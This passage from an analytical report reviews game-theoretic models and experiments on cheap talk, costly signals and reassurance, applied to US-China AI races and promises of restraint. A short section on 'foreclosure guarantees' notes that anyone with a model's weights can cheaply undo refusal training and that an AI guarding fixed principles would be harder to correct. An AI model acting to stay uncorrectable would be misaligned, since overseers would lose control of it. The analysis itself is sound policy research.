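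Unlike Fearon's model, Trager's has only a few possible compromises and leaves each side unsure how the other values them. For the size of a demand to reveal a state's resolve, a compromise must be worth something to the state demanding more, and the larger demand must risk failing even if the other side believes the threat behind it. A modest offer then reveals some weakness. States sometimes make one anyway, because they would rather look weak than get nothing.

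A third party can also make words informative. Trager (2015), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, considers what would happen if American officials told Taiwan, even privately, that they supported full independence. Taiwan would be more likely to move towards independence, China would be more likely to attack, and the United States would have to fight or abandon the island. An American government unwilling to fight would avoid creating that situation, so Chinese officials who learned of the commitment would be right to take it seriously. Such a promise is informative only if the backer and its protégé want similar things. The backer must also be strong enough to embolden the protégé, but not so strong that the adversary would give up everything without a fight, because then promising support would carry no risk.

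### Talk about whether to bargain, and over what

Ramsay, who proved the pessimistic results on the security dilemma with Acharya, found a larger role for talk in *Cheap talk diplomacy, voluntary negotiations, and variable bargaining power* (2011). In his model, states talk first and then choose whether to fight at once or bargain. In Fearon's model A simply names its terms, whereas in Ramsay's, bargaining may have several equilibria with different terms, and what the states say beforehand can influence which one they reach. Fearon cites a related economic model by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons, in which cheap talk signals a willingness to negotiate seriously. A party that is eager for a deal can admit it and accept somewhat worse terms, because the admission makes negotiations more likely to go ahead, while a party that would not much mind failure holds out for better terms. The weakness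 of this approach, as Trager notes, is that it relies on several equilibria existing before anyone speaks.

In Fearon's model, A knows that B wants as much as it can get and is unsure only of B's cost of fighting. *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* instead makes A unsure which policy B prefers. B may then have no reason to lie, since a false answer could get it a policy it likes less, and talk can lead to peace where the states would otherwise have fought. An AI example might be a government that wants tight limits on military systems and loose ones on commercial models. It would gain nothing from convincing its rival that it wanted the opposite.

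### Public and private channels

Fearon treats each state as a single actor with no domestic audience. Leaders who have a domestic audience may gain credibility by threatening in public, because backing down would then hurt them politically. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) adds that the state receiving the threat has a domestic audience too. A public threat makes it humiliating for that state to give way, and Kurizaki finds that a private threat of limited credibility can be just as compelling as a fully credible public one.

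Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the target would lose 30 points in a war and 10 by conceding privately. It concedes if it thinks the chance of war is above one in three. If conceding publicly would mean losing a further 15 points through loss of face, it concedes only if it thinks the chance of war is above 83%. A private threat that the target thinks is 40% likely to be genuine therefore works as well as a public one that it thinks is 90% likely to be genuine.

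*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) comes closer to AI diplomacy because it models reassurance. Two groups meet repeatedly in a stag hunt. Each is permanently "normal" or "bad", and bad groups always choose conflict. Leaders serve briefly and remember the last encounter only imprecisely. Before each meeting, the older leader can send the younger one a private reassurance. A free reassurance would reveal nothing, for the reason Aumann gave, so in the model sending one lowers the sender's payoff.

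They then add a small chance that a costly reassurance and its outcome leak to the public. If the public learns that both sides held back, peace can last permanently, because only normal groups hold back. If it learns that conflict followed, both sides may expect conflict from then on and keep choosing it, even if both are normal. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov favour public pledges where institutions can build on a first success, and private channels elsewhere.

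Their argument for private channels is weaker than their argument about the two traps. It depends on leaders sending a private reassurance only when they have an alarming memory of the other side, and the proof of this has an inequality reversed. A leader with a calmer memory thinks the other side is more likely to be normal, and so more likely to respond. Under the paper's payoffs, that leader would gain more from sending the reassurance and would send it too.

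### From threats to promises of restraint

If the target of a threat refuses to yield, the threatener must soon either fight or back down, and everyone sees which. But if a state breaks a promise not to train more powerful AI systems, a rival may not find out for years, because the training happens inside the state's own data centres.

That delay badly weakens Sartori's mechanism. Suppose a government gains 1 point a year by secretly breaking a pause, until its rival finds out. If discovery is certain after a year, a loss of credibility worth more than 1 point is enough to deter it. If the chance of discovery is 10% a year, the breach lasts ten years on average and the loss must exceed 10 points. If five years of secret work were enough for a decisive lead, the government would have a 59% chance of reaching it undetected, and might then no longer care whether anyone believed it. A decade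 without a detected breach also does little to build a good reputation, because outsiders can't tell a kept promise from one broken in secret. Reputation supports promises about things a rival can see fairly quickly, such as publishing a test result or answering a hotline.

Trager's argument about the risk of a breach in relations does not make promises of restraint more credible. A false threat endangers the sender because a listener who believes it may arm, whereas a listener who believes a false promise of restraint relaxes. The argument does give a reason to believe an open refusal. A government that says it will press ahead with advanced AI whatever others do invites its rival to speed up, cut off supplies and recruit allies, so it probably means what it says. As in the Osirak case, a government that expected a strong reaction to its plans would have good reason to sound cooperative.

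In Trager's two-issue model, if a government offers to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions but refuses any limit on the size of its AI models, the refusal helps show its rival where an agreement might be possible. It does not follow that the government will keep its promise about launch decisions, because the sender in the model gains from the other side's concessions and makes no promise that it could break.

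A rival can also learn from the scope of a demand. A government that holds out for mutual inspections when a vague joint declaration is available risks getting neither, and its willingness to take that risk suggests that it values inspections. The inference fails if the government never wanted an agreement, because it then loses nothing by demanding strict inspections in the hope of a refusal.

The argument about third parties might extend to private companies, although Trager does not make this case. If a government promised its rival a pause and repeated the promise to its own AI companies and their investors, they could respond by cancelling data centres. A government that planned to race would want to avoid those cancellations, so repeating the promise makes it more credible, but only if officials cannot quietly tell the companies to carry on.

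Ramsay's mechanism helps governments start negotiations and settle on one of several acceptable agreements, but it gives them no reason to comply afterwards. A government's statements about which rules it prefers are more believable, provided that its rival is unsure of those preferences and the government has no interest in misleading that rival. Neither condition holds when a government merely says that it would like everyone to slow down.

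Kurizaki's argument implies that Beijing could slow a project more easily after a private American request than after a public ultimatum, and the same holds for Washington. But no domestic audience can punish a leader for breaking a private promise. A public record of restraint is also weaker evidence of sincerity in AI than in Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, where the record is accurate and a bad group never holds back. An insincere government could announce a pause, get credit for it and continue the work in secret.

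Fearon's second explanation for war involves no hidden information. Even rivals that are completely honest about their present intentions may be unable to make binding promises about their future conduct. Before 1914, for example, Russia might have wished to promise not to press too hard in the Balkans as its army grew. Austria and Germany had no way to enforce such a promise, and a stronger Russia would have had every incentive to ask for more.

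## Models of costly signals, and what advanced AI does to them

A government whose words carry no weight can try to pay for credibility, for example by scrapping a weapon or admitting inspectors. The payment marks it out as cooperative only if an exploiting government would refuse to pay. This is the separating condition:

exploiter's gain from winning the rival's trust < price < cooperator's gain from winning it

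### Who would pay the price

Suppose two kinds of government each want a rival to pause AI development. The cooperator would pause too, and winning the rival's trust is worth 40 points to it. The exploiter would secretly continue and pull ahead, so the rival's trust is worth 60 points to it. Either can back its promise to pause by scrapping a data centre. The cooperator would scrap one worth up to 40 points and the exploiter one worth up to 60, so no sacrifice of this kind can show that a government is a cooperator. If the data centre is worth 50 points, only an exploiter would scrap it, and a rival that took this as a sign of good faith would be mistaken.

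Inspection hurts exploiters more than cooperators. Suppose that hosting foreign inspectors sets any government back 10 points through disruption and lost secrets, and that the inspectors catch 80% of cheats. An exploiter gains 60 points from its promise if it isn't caught. If it is caught, it gains nothing and loses a further 20 when the rival retaliates. Its average return is 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 20 − 10 = −14, so it keeps the inspectors out. The cooperator isn't cheating and comes out 30 points ahead.

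| What the government does | Cooperator's net gain | Exploiter's net gain | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraps a data centre worth 30 | 10 | 30 | Both |
| Scraps a data centre worth 50 | −10 | 10 | Only the exploiter |
| Scraps a data centre worth 70 | −30 | −10 | Neither |
| Admits inspectors who catch 80% of cheats | 30 | −14 | Only the cooperator |

With these figures, inspection works if inspectors catch more than 62.5% of cheats. If a secret lead in AI were worth 600 instead of 60, they would have to catch more than 95%.

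A signal that costs the cooperator and the exploiter the same can also separate them, but only if the cooperator has more to gain. If a government that greatly feared losing control of AI valued a mutual pause at 80, and an exploiter's gain was still 60, a signal costing 70 would separate the two. According to Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, the general rule is that a credible signal must be costly to a dishonest sender but need not cost an honest one anything.

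### Four kinds of cost

In 1997 Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal, with military threats in mind. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) quotes his definitions. A sunk cost leaves the sender worse off at the outset but does not change how attractive fighting is compared with giving way. Tying hands does the sender no harm at first but leaves her worse off if she later backs down, as when a leader makes a public threat.

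Quek noticed that these two kinds differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining these distinctions gives four classes.

| | Cost is the same whatever the sender does later | Cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pays now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Sender pays later | Installment costs | Tying hands |

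Installment costs are future payments that the sender will owe whatever happens. If the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek estimates the upkeep of one NATO nuclear base at about $260 million a year. Some installments are inescapable, but the sender can stop paying others, so a promise to keep paying those needs something else to make it credible.

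A sender incurs reducible costs immediately but can recover them by following through. Quek's example is bomb shelters, which cost money now but reduce a country's losses if it goes to war, so building them makes a threat to fight more believable. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the Guantanamo base. Soviet intelligence also learned that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, and Khrushchev received that report just before he wrote to propose a settlement.

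Real signals usually mix the classes. Mobilising troops incurs sunk costs, but it also improves the chances of winning and puts the leader's reputation at stake. In Quek's survey experiments, each of the four kinds of cost made a threat more credible when it was high.

### Why reassurance is harder than threatening

These classes come from the study of threats, and Yoder argues that they work less well for reassurance. A state that means to fight and buys troops and weapons to prove it also gets some use out of them. A peaceful state that disarms to prove its intentions becomes more vulnerable to the rival it is reassuring and to everyone else. It may therefore offer only small concessions, which a hostile state can easily copy. A government that limited its own AI models to reassure one rival would face the same difficulty, because it would also fall behind all the others.

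Tying hands is also less useful, because voters have less reason to punish a leader who breaks a promise to go easy on a foreign rival than one who backs down from a threat. In a passage that Yoder quotes, Fearon adds that leaders and circumstances change over time, so long-term commitments do not attach to a particular leader as a vow made during a crisis does.

Signals are also harder to interpret when the sender is growing stronger. A rising state with hostile aims does best to cooperate while it is weak, so that other states don't try to stop its rise. Yoder applies this to China in the early 2000s, when its cooperation with American-led institutions was consistent with either friendly or hostile long-term aims. The United States would be in the same position if Chinese officials expected it to reach very powerful AI first. They could infer little from its good behaviour before then about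 how it would behave afterwards.

Yoder adds that receivers often cannot tell which issue motivated an act. A government might refuse AI inspections to protect its companies' trade secrets or to hide a weapons project, and only the second need worry a rival. But a government hiding a weapons project would also say it was protecting trade secrets.

Kydd's answer to such problems is to build trust in stages. In his example, two states might first sign a trade treaty and then, reassured by each other's conduct, sign a more important security treaty.

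The sizes of the stages matter, though. Suppose an exploiter would gain 5 points by keeping the first agreement, 20 by breaking it and 50 by breaking the second. Breaking the first ends the cooperation, so the exploiter would get 20 by cheating at once and 55 by waiting. It therefore keeps the first agreement, and other states learn nothing from its good conduct. If breaking the second agreement were worth only 10, the exploiter would get just 15 by waiting, so it would cheat at once. A state that kept the first agreement would then have shown that it was not an exploiter.

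An early step is therefore informative only if cheating on it is tempting compared with cheating later. This method suits AI poorly if the last step is to hold back when a decisive lead is within reach. Cheating at that point could be worth more than cheating on all the earlier steps combined, so an exploiter would behave well until then.

Yoder suggests that the receiver can sometimes help by hedging regardless of what the sender does, which leaves a hostile sender with less to gain from pretending. In the data centre example, a receiver that joined a pause but kept a reserve programme ready might cut the exploiter's gain from 60 to 30 and the cooperator's only from 40 to 35. Giving up a data centre worth 32 would then separate the two, because only the cooperator would gain more than it gave up.

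### AI policies as costly signals

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the four classes to AI.

| Class | Examples in the brief |
|---|---|
| Tying hands | Unilateral policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public commitments to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
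| Installment costs | Sustained verification of AI systems, tools that account for the AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Investment in more interpretable models, commitments to help develop investment standards, alternative design principles |

The brief defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender incurs a cost if it breaks its word. This definition covers tying hands but leaves out sunk and installment costs, which the sender incurs even if it keeps its word.

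Several of the tying-hands examples are close to cheap talk. A vote in a multilateral body or a policy statement ties hands only if somebody can detect a breach and punish it. A public commitment to test models is a somewhat stronger signal, because legislators and journalists can ask to see the results.

Licensing seems misclassified as a sunk cost. Companies have to comply every year, and a later government can repeal the rules, so licensing resembles an installment that the sender can stop paying. Companies also bear much of the cost, rather than the government. Testing facilities are a real sunk cost, but a government racing to build military AI would want them too, since it needs its weapons to work.

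Interpretable models, whose inner workings people can understand, have a similar weakness. A reducible cost supports a promise of restraint only if the sender must show restraint to recover the money. Spending on interpretability produces AI that its owners understand better, and a racing government gets that benefit too. A commitment to help write investment standards has little upfront cost to recover, so it is better classed as tying hands.

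Verification and chip accounting are the most promising examples, mainly because they could expose secret work and less because of their running costs. Like inspection, they would therefore burden an exploiter more. But they reassure a rival only if the rival can see and trust the results. A chip register that only one government could read, whether American or Chinese, would do little to reassure the other.

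The CSET brief covers signals about democratic values and signals from private companies, as well as reassurance between rivals. Some of its examples could show that a government is careful with AI, but that government may still intend to beat its rivals.

### A promise from a future superpower

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a particularly hard case, in which the United States is on course to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks, well before anyone else. Its rivals fear that this will bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely, and they might start a preventive war. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but a rival could act on the fear alone.

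Restraint here means that the United States would build the AI rather than pause, but would promise not to use it to threaten other countries' survival. The rival therefore has to judge what the United States would do after winning the race.

Their appendix models this as a game. An American government is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, America gains its advantage and decides whether to use it against the rival. For illustration, suppose a preventive war gives each side a payoff of −40. Conquest gives America 100 if its government is aggressive and 0 if it is restrained, and gives the rival −200. If America leaves the rival alone, both sides get 0.

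Sunk costs fail here for the same reason scrapping a data centre did. A restrained government will pay up to 40 for a signal that prevents the war. An aggressive government avoids the war and also gets its conquest, so it will pay up to 140. The aggressive government will therefore pay any price the restrained one would. Installment costs fail too, because America must pay them however it uses its advantage.

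Installments might be more useful outside the model. If America agreed to continuous inspections and then expelled the inspectors, its rivals would have some warning. In the model, a warning is useless because the rival has already passed up its only chance to act.

Tying hands can keep the rival safe without revealing which kind of government America has. If breaking the promise would reduce an aggressive government's payoff by at least 100, that government no longer gains from conquest. It still makes the promise, because keeping it is better than a preventive war. Both kinds of government therefore send the same signal, so the rival learns nothing about American intentions.

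Reducible costs achieve the same result with a deposit. America hands over something worth at least 100 and recovers it only by leaving the rival alone. A restrained government will put down a deposit of any size because it expects to get it back.

| Kind of cost | Most a restrained government would stake | Most an aggressive government would stake | When the signal protects the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
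| Sunk or installment | 40 | 140 | Never |
| Tying hands | No limit | No limit | Penalty of at least 100 |
| Reducible | No limit | No limit | Deposit of at least 100 |

Patell and Guest find one exception, in which tying hands or posting a deposit does separate the two kinds of government. The aggressive government would have to be so afraid of leaving its advantage unused and letting the rival catch up that it would rather fight the preventive war. With these numbers, that fear would have to be worth at least 40 and the penalty at least 140.

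So an analyst has to ask whether an insincere government would have taken a costly action, which the likelihood ratio measures, and whether such a government would still want to cheat after taking it.

Inspections solved the earlier problem but do not solve this one. Breaking a pause requires running data centres, which inspectors might find, but a government that plans to use its power aggressively in five years may be doing nothing today that a restrained government would not.

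### When power and intentions change

Patell and Guest identify two ways in which advanced AI weakens costly signals. One is the power shift problem. A penalty has to deter the sender even after AI has transformed the sender's position. A penalty worth 100 deters a conquest worth 100, but not one whose value has risen to 1,000. If AI makes a country vastly richer, a sum that looks enormous today may also become trivial.

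Audience costs are especially vulnerable to advanced AI. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. A state with a decisive advantage might not need other states' trust either. Some cost would probably remain, since the United States might prefer to be admired rather than feared, but Patell and Guest do not expect that to be enough.

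The type shift problem is that a government's aims can change. A new president may want something different, or the same president may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. In the example, the rival loses 40 by fighting and 200 if America conquers it, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of conquest is above 20%. Suppose a signal proves that the present American government is restrained, but each year there is a 5% chance that an aggressive government takes over for good. The chance that this has happened is 18.5% after four years and 22.6% after five, so even a perfect signal would not reassure a rival that expected America's advantage to arrive in five years.

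The appendix also applies this reasoning to tying hands, but the reasoning fails there. If the penalty is large enough to deter an aggressive government, it also deters a restrained government that later becomes aggressive. That change would matter only if the new leaders valued conquest more than the penalty, or could escape it. Penalties and deposits are therefore vulnerable mainly to changes in power, whereas signals that reveal intentions are also vulnerable to changes in intentions. This is another reason to prefer penalties and deposits, if they can be made large enough.

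### Deposits, automatic penalties and locks

Reducible costs do better than ordinary promises because they don't depend on indignant voters or foreign governments. Patell and Guest suggest an escrow, in which a third party holds American assets and keeps them if America breaks its word. If the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until the day after to break its promise. Patell and Guest therefore propose a deposit that America can use without getting it back. America could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and run them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips after a breach.

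Size is again a problem, since a deposit that Congress would accept today might be too small to matter later. One of their more speculative ideas is to deposit things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. An aggressive America might also take its deposit back by force. That would be harder if the host could destroy the assets as soon as an attack began, because America would then have to strike the host and its main target at the same time.

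Automatic penalties would mean that nobody has to decide on punishment. For example, evidence of an American first strike might trigger a power cut at important military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint of serious non-compliance would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The larger the automatic penalty, the more America would worry about an enemy faking the evidence.

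A foreclosure guarantee goes further and makes conquest impossible, or nearly so. America could build AI that lacked the necessary abilities, or AI that refused to use them against other countries even when its operators ordered it to. This would reassure a rival completely, if the rival could be sure of it. Patell and Guest set out what that would take:

- Developers would need a reliable way to make AI refuse certain requests. Current methods often fail, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo them.
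- The rival would have to verify that every powerful American system it knew about was safe, and also that there were no others. The latter might require tracking much of the computing power in the United States.
- The guarantee would have to cover inventions as well as AI systems, because an AI that refused to attack anyone might still help to design a weapon that people could use.
- Each generation of AI would have to pass the guarantee on to the next one it helped to build.

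Passing on the guarantee creates its own danger, because an AI system that permanently protected one set of principles would be harder for developers to correct if its goals turned out to be wrong.

Weapons might be easier to restrict than general-purpose AI. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such weapons would have to make up most of the arsenal, and they would have to detect attacks reliably even if either side tried to fake or hide one. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, since it would only have to determine its location.

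For the near future, they propose more modest steps that they think might together reassure rivals. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could tighten its control over the use of force. The details would matter, because a law could miss the attacks that worry rivals. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might do neither. New rules can also alarm a rival by suggesting that America expects to have new weapons.

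### A rival with doubts needs less convincing

So far the rival has been certain that America will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest regard this certainty as unrealistic. A real rival might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that America is on track to get it, or that America would use it for conquest. It might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint would have to last only until then.

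These doubts greatly reduce the reassurance required. Suppose the rival in the example thinks there is a 60% chance that America is aggressive. If the rival is sure that America will gain a decisive advantage, American signals must lower that estimate to 20% to prevent an attack. That takes a likelihood ratio of 6, the same as for the invented data centre inspection at the start of this report.

Now suppose the rival thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that America will get it if so, and a 60% chance that America is aggressive. The rival then puts the chance of conquest at 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 25%. To bring this below 20%, America only has to lower the rival's estimate of its aggressiveness from 60% to just under 48%. That requires a likelihood ratio of about 1.65, which several modest, independent signals might achieve together.

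The argument is sound, but the fall in the likelihood ratio a rival requires may be temporary. As AI improves, the rival could become more confident that a decisive advantage is possible and that America will get it. The required ratio would then rise back towards 6, just as growing American power was making promises less reliable.

Avoiding war is also much easier than achieving mutual restraint. A rival that thinks there is a 48% chance that America is aggressive might decide not to attack but still race as fast as it can. In the stag hunt described earlier, it would hold back only if it was at least 87.5% confident that America would too.

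### Whether a racing state should show its strength

Governments also send signals about how advanced their technology is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each chooses how much performance to give up for safety. The winner deploys the technology and, if it has neglected safety, may cause a disaster that harms both states.

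The result depends partly on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. In the extreme case the better performer always wins. If both states know each other's capabilities, the model then gives a simple formula:

leader's level of safety = capability gap ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

Enmity, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how much a state minds its rival winning. When enmity is 0.9, the leader can be completely safe with a gap of 0.9, but the risk of disaster is 50% with a gap of 0.45 and 90% with a gap of 0.09.

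Openness about capabilities therefore leads states to compete less if they discover a wide gap, but to take fewer safety precautions if they discover a narrow one. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive, in which case the danger from close races outweighs the benefit of openness.

The model takes each state's information as given, so any advice about what to reveal is an inference from the model. A state with a large lead seems to have reason to prove it, so that its rival gives up. In a decisive race, a state that is only slightly ahead has reason to keep quiet. But if states with large leads usually advertised them, rivals would learn that silence suggests a close race.

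Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the value of proof with the missile race of the 1950s. In October 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He offered no proof, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. They cite Sputnik, which the Soviet Union also launched in October 1957, as a demonstration that intensified a race by prompting the United States to speed up its own programme. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and avoided provoking a race.

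These cases fit the model only if the United States saw itself as far behind in missiles and close behind in space at the same time. That may be right, but the fit depends heavily on how the cases are classified. A government today would have to judge both how large the gap is and how decisive the race is before it knew whether openness would help.

A state that is behind in an AI race may be more dangerous than the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard in a moderately hostile race does not deploy a risky technology until it has caught up. If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it may gamble on deploying early, since that is its best chance of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar effect among human participants. A laggard considering this gamble has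 reason to sound patient, because a leader that expected it might rush to deploy first. The laggard's calls for caution are therefore weak evidence that it is being cautious.

The leader can offer the laggard something in return for waiting. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The pact is self-enforcing, but when the rewards of leadership are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between the two. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models competing firms, finds that transparency adds to the value of trust in some conditions and substitutes for it in others.

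A credible promise of restraint could make a race safer even if nobody was contemplating war. Enmity would fall if each state expected to survive the other's victory with its sovereignty intact. In the formula above, with a gap of 0.45, reducing enmity from 0.9 to 0.45 would raise the leader's safety from 50% to 100%. Without such a promise, a leader that proved how far ahead it was might discourage its rival from racing but also give the rival a reason to attack.

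## Experiments on promises, threats and reassurance

Most signalling models assume that people work out what a liar would say and discount the words accordingly. Researchers have tested this with laboratory games, in which students play each other for small sums, and with survey experiments, in which members of the public read about an imaginary crisis and say what they expect to happen.

### Promises in a stag hunt

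Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's argument that a promise of restraint in a stag hunt tells the listener nothing. The subjects, 252 students in Barcelona who earned about $10 each, played ten rounds in anonymous pairs that changed each round. In the main version, one player in each pair marked an intended move on a slip of paper, and then both players chose. The moves had neutral labels, and one corresponded to holding back. Charness also ran versions without messages, with the sender choosing a move before writing the message, and with prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

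| Version | Senders who promised restraint | Promises kept | Pairs in which both held back | Likelihood ratio of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | – | 16% | – |
| Stag hunt, promise before choice | 95% | 94% | 86% | 1.6 |
| Stag hunt, choice before promise | 82% | 57% | 38% | 1.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, promise before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% | 1.0 |

Some of the main sessions used Aumann's payoffs, multiplied by ten. In those sessions, senders kept 79 of their 89 promises (89%), just above the 87.5% needed to justify trust.

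The last column of the table, which follows from Charness's counts, is more surprising because the promise was about equally weak evidence in both versions. When the promise came first, 296 of the 300 senders who held back had promised to, but so had 19 of the 30 who did not. When the choice came first, 84 of the 85 who held back promised to, as did 63 of the 95 who did not. The big difference was in the senders' choices, with 91% holding back when they wrote the message first, compared with 47% when they chose first.

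So the promise seems to have worked mainly by changing the sender's behaviour. This fits Farrell's reply to Aumann, which relied on the idea that the sender had not yet decided what to do. As in Baliga and Sjöström's model, the likelihood ratio captures little of the effect of talk.

The result for senders who chose first is less certain than the others, because it comes from only six groups of six students and the groups behaved very differently. Senders and listeners in one group held back in 3 of the 46 choices that went with a promise, while those in another held back in all 60. By the strictest statistical test, play in this version did not differ from play without messages.

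If governments commit money to AI programmes before they talk about restraint, the 57% figure is a better guide than the 94%. Even that figure was too low to justify trust, because a listener in that version needed to be about 86% confident. In the prisoner's dilemma, promises were worthless, and the students seem to have known it. Most senders promised restraint and then broke their word, and fewer than one listener in ten showed restraint after hearing the promise.

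Clark, Kay and Sefton, whose results favoured Aumann, let both players send messages by computer. Players held back 42% of the time with messages and 19% without. When Charness repeated the game with the same payoffs but only one sender, using pen and paper, players held back 90% of the time. He suggests that messages may be harder to interpret when both players send them, that people may trust handwriting more, or that the two groups of students may have had different expectations of their fellow players. The first explanation would matter for diplomacy, where both sides talk. But in a similar game that Charness describes, where a player who raced gained nothing from the other's restraint, both players reached the better outcome 90% of the time with two-way messages and only 53% with one-way messages.

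Players can also learn from each other's past conduct. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared cheap talk with information about a partner's previous move in three games, including the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Messages helped more than information about past moves when the game gave players reason to believe them, but otherwise helped less. A government that thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma should therefore give more weight to what its rival has done than to what its rival says.

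### Free threats between strangers

*Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) uses a game with much sharper conflict than a stag hunt, where both sides prefer the same outcome. A defender faces eight challengers in turn, and each decides whether to enter the defender's territory. One defender in three is strong and prefers to fight. The others would rather give way, but fighting early challengers may deter later ones, who can see what happened.

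The students first played five repetitions without messages. The defenders could then send each challenger a message saying whether they would fight. Because the message was private and the two players would not meet again in that sequence, a defender could bluff without harming their reputation. In theory, every defender should threaten to fight and every challenger should ignore the threat.

Almost all the defenders made threats, but the threats still deterred challengers. In the first round, 83% of challengers entered when there were no messages, and 38% entered after a threat. In the second round, if the first challenger had stayed out and so revealed nothing about the defender, threats reduced entry from 100% to 52%. Even when the defender had already backed down against another challenger, entry fell slightly, from 95% to 85%.

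Threats also changed the defenders' behaviour. Weak defenders were more likely to fight in the first round if they had said they would. Defenders who had already backed down once fought 17% of the time when they could send threats and less than 3% of the time when they could not. As in Barcelona, some people apparently acted on what they had said, even though nothing obliged them to.

Tingley and Walter suggest that some players did not fully understand the game, and that a threat showed the challenger that the defender understood it. They also mention that players may dislike lying and want to be consistent. Practice could explain some of the fall in entry too. Every student played without messages first, and the theory predicts that challengers who understand the game will stay out in the early rounds.

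The most useful result for governments is how quickly threats lost their effect. After the second round, they no longer deterred challengers from entering against a defender who had not yet backed down, and by the later rounds challengers were slightly more likely to enter after a threat. By then they could see how the defender had treated other challengers, and they relied on that. Cheap talk was most persuasive when the listener knew almost nothing else about the speaker. American and Chinese officials have decades of evidence about each other, but much less about how the other side would behave with very powerful AI.

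### Putting a price on a threat

If people respond to threats that cost nothing to make, they should find costly threats even more convincing. Quek tested this in December 2017 with 1,707 American adults, recruited online. They read that Country X had threatened war with Country Z unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each respondent read about one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

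| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only when X could recover it by following through. For the other three kinds of cost, the average score was slightly lower at low cost than at no cost, but the differences could be due to chance. Quek links this to Fearon's conjecture that a small, half-hearted signal suggests the sender isn't resolved enough to send a larger one. High costs had a larger effect, though the evidence is weakest for installment costs, where the rise from 4.00 to 4.35 could be due to chance.

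In the no-cost column, average scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four experiments. The threat was equally free of cost in each, but the descriptions differed. Wording alone therefore moved the scores by 1.34 points, more than a high cost did in three of the four experiments. Among respondents who read the sunk-cost wording, 54% found the no-cost threat credible.

In an earlier set of games for money, Quek found that senders with strong resolve were more likely to pay for a costly signal, as theory predicts, but receivers were no more likely to give way when they saw one. Free threats deterred 51% of receivers in the online version and 56% in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A government could therefore send a costly signal of its resolve and gain little more than it would from a free statement.

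All of these experiments concern threats of war. If the result for reducible costs also held for promises, it would support Patell and Guest's idea of a deposit that a country recovers by keeping its word, since respondents seem to have understood that logic easily. But people who believe a country will fight to get its money back may not believe it will stay peaceful for the same reason.

### Whether voters punish leaders who break their word

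A public commitment constrains a leader only if breaking it would harm the leader and foreign observers expect that harm. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence of such harm, using experiments within opinion surveys. Respondents disapproved more of leaders who made a threat and then backed down than of leaders who stayed out. Disapproval grew with the level of escalation and was strongest among politically active citizens.

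This evidence did not show whether the penalty would be large enough to change a leader's decision, because fighting a war also has political costs. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, therefore used two survey experiments to measure approval of the president after every possible outcome, including war. Snyder and Borghard raise the more basic objection that supporters of the theory have shown very little evidence of audience costs in real rather than simulated crises.

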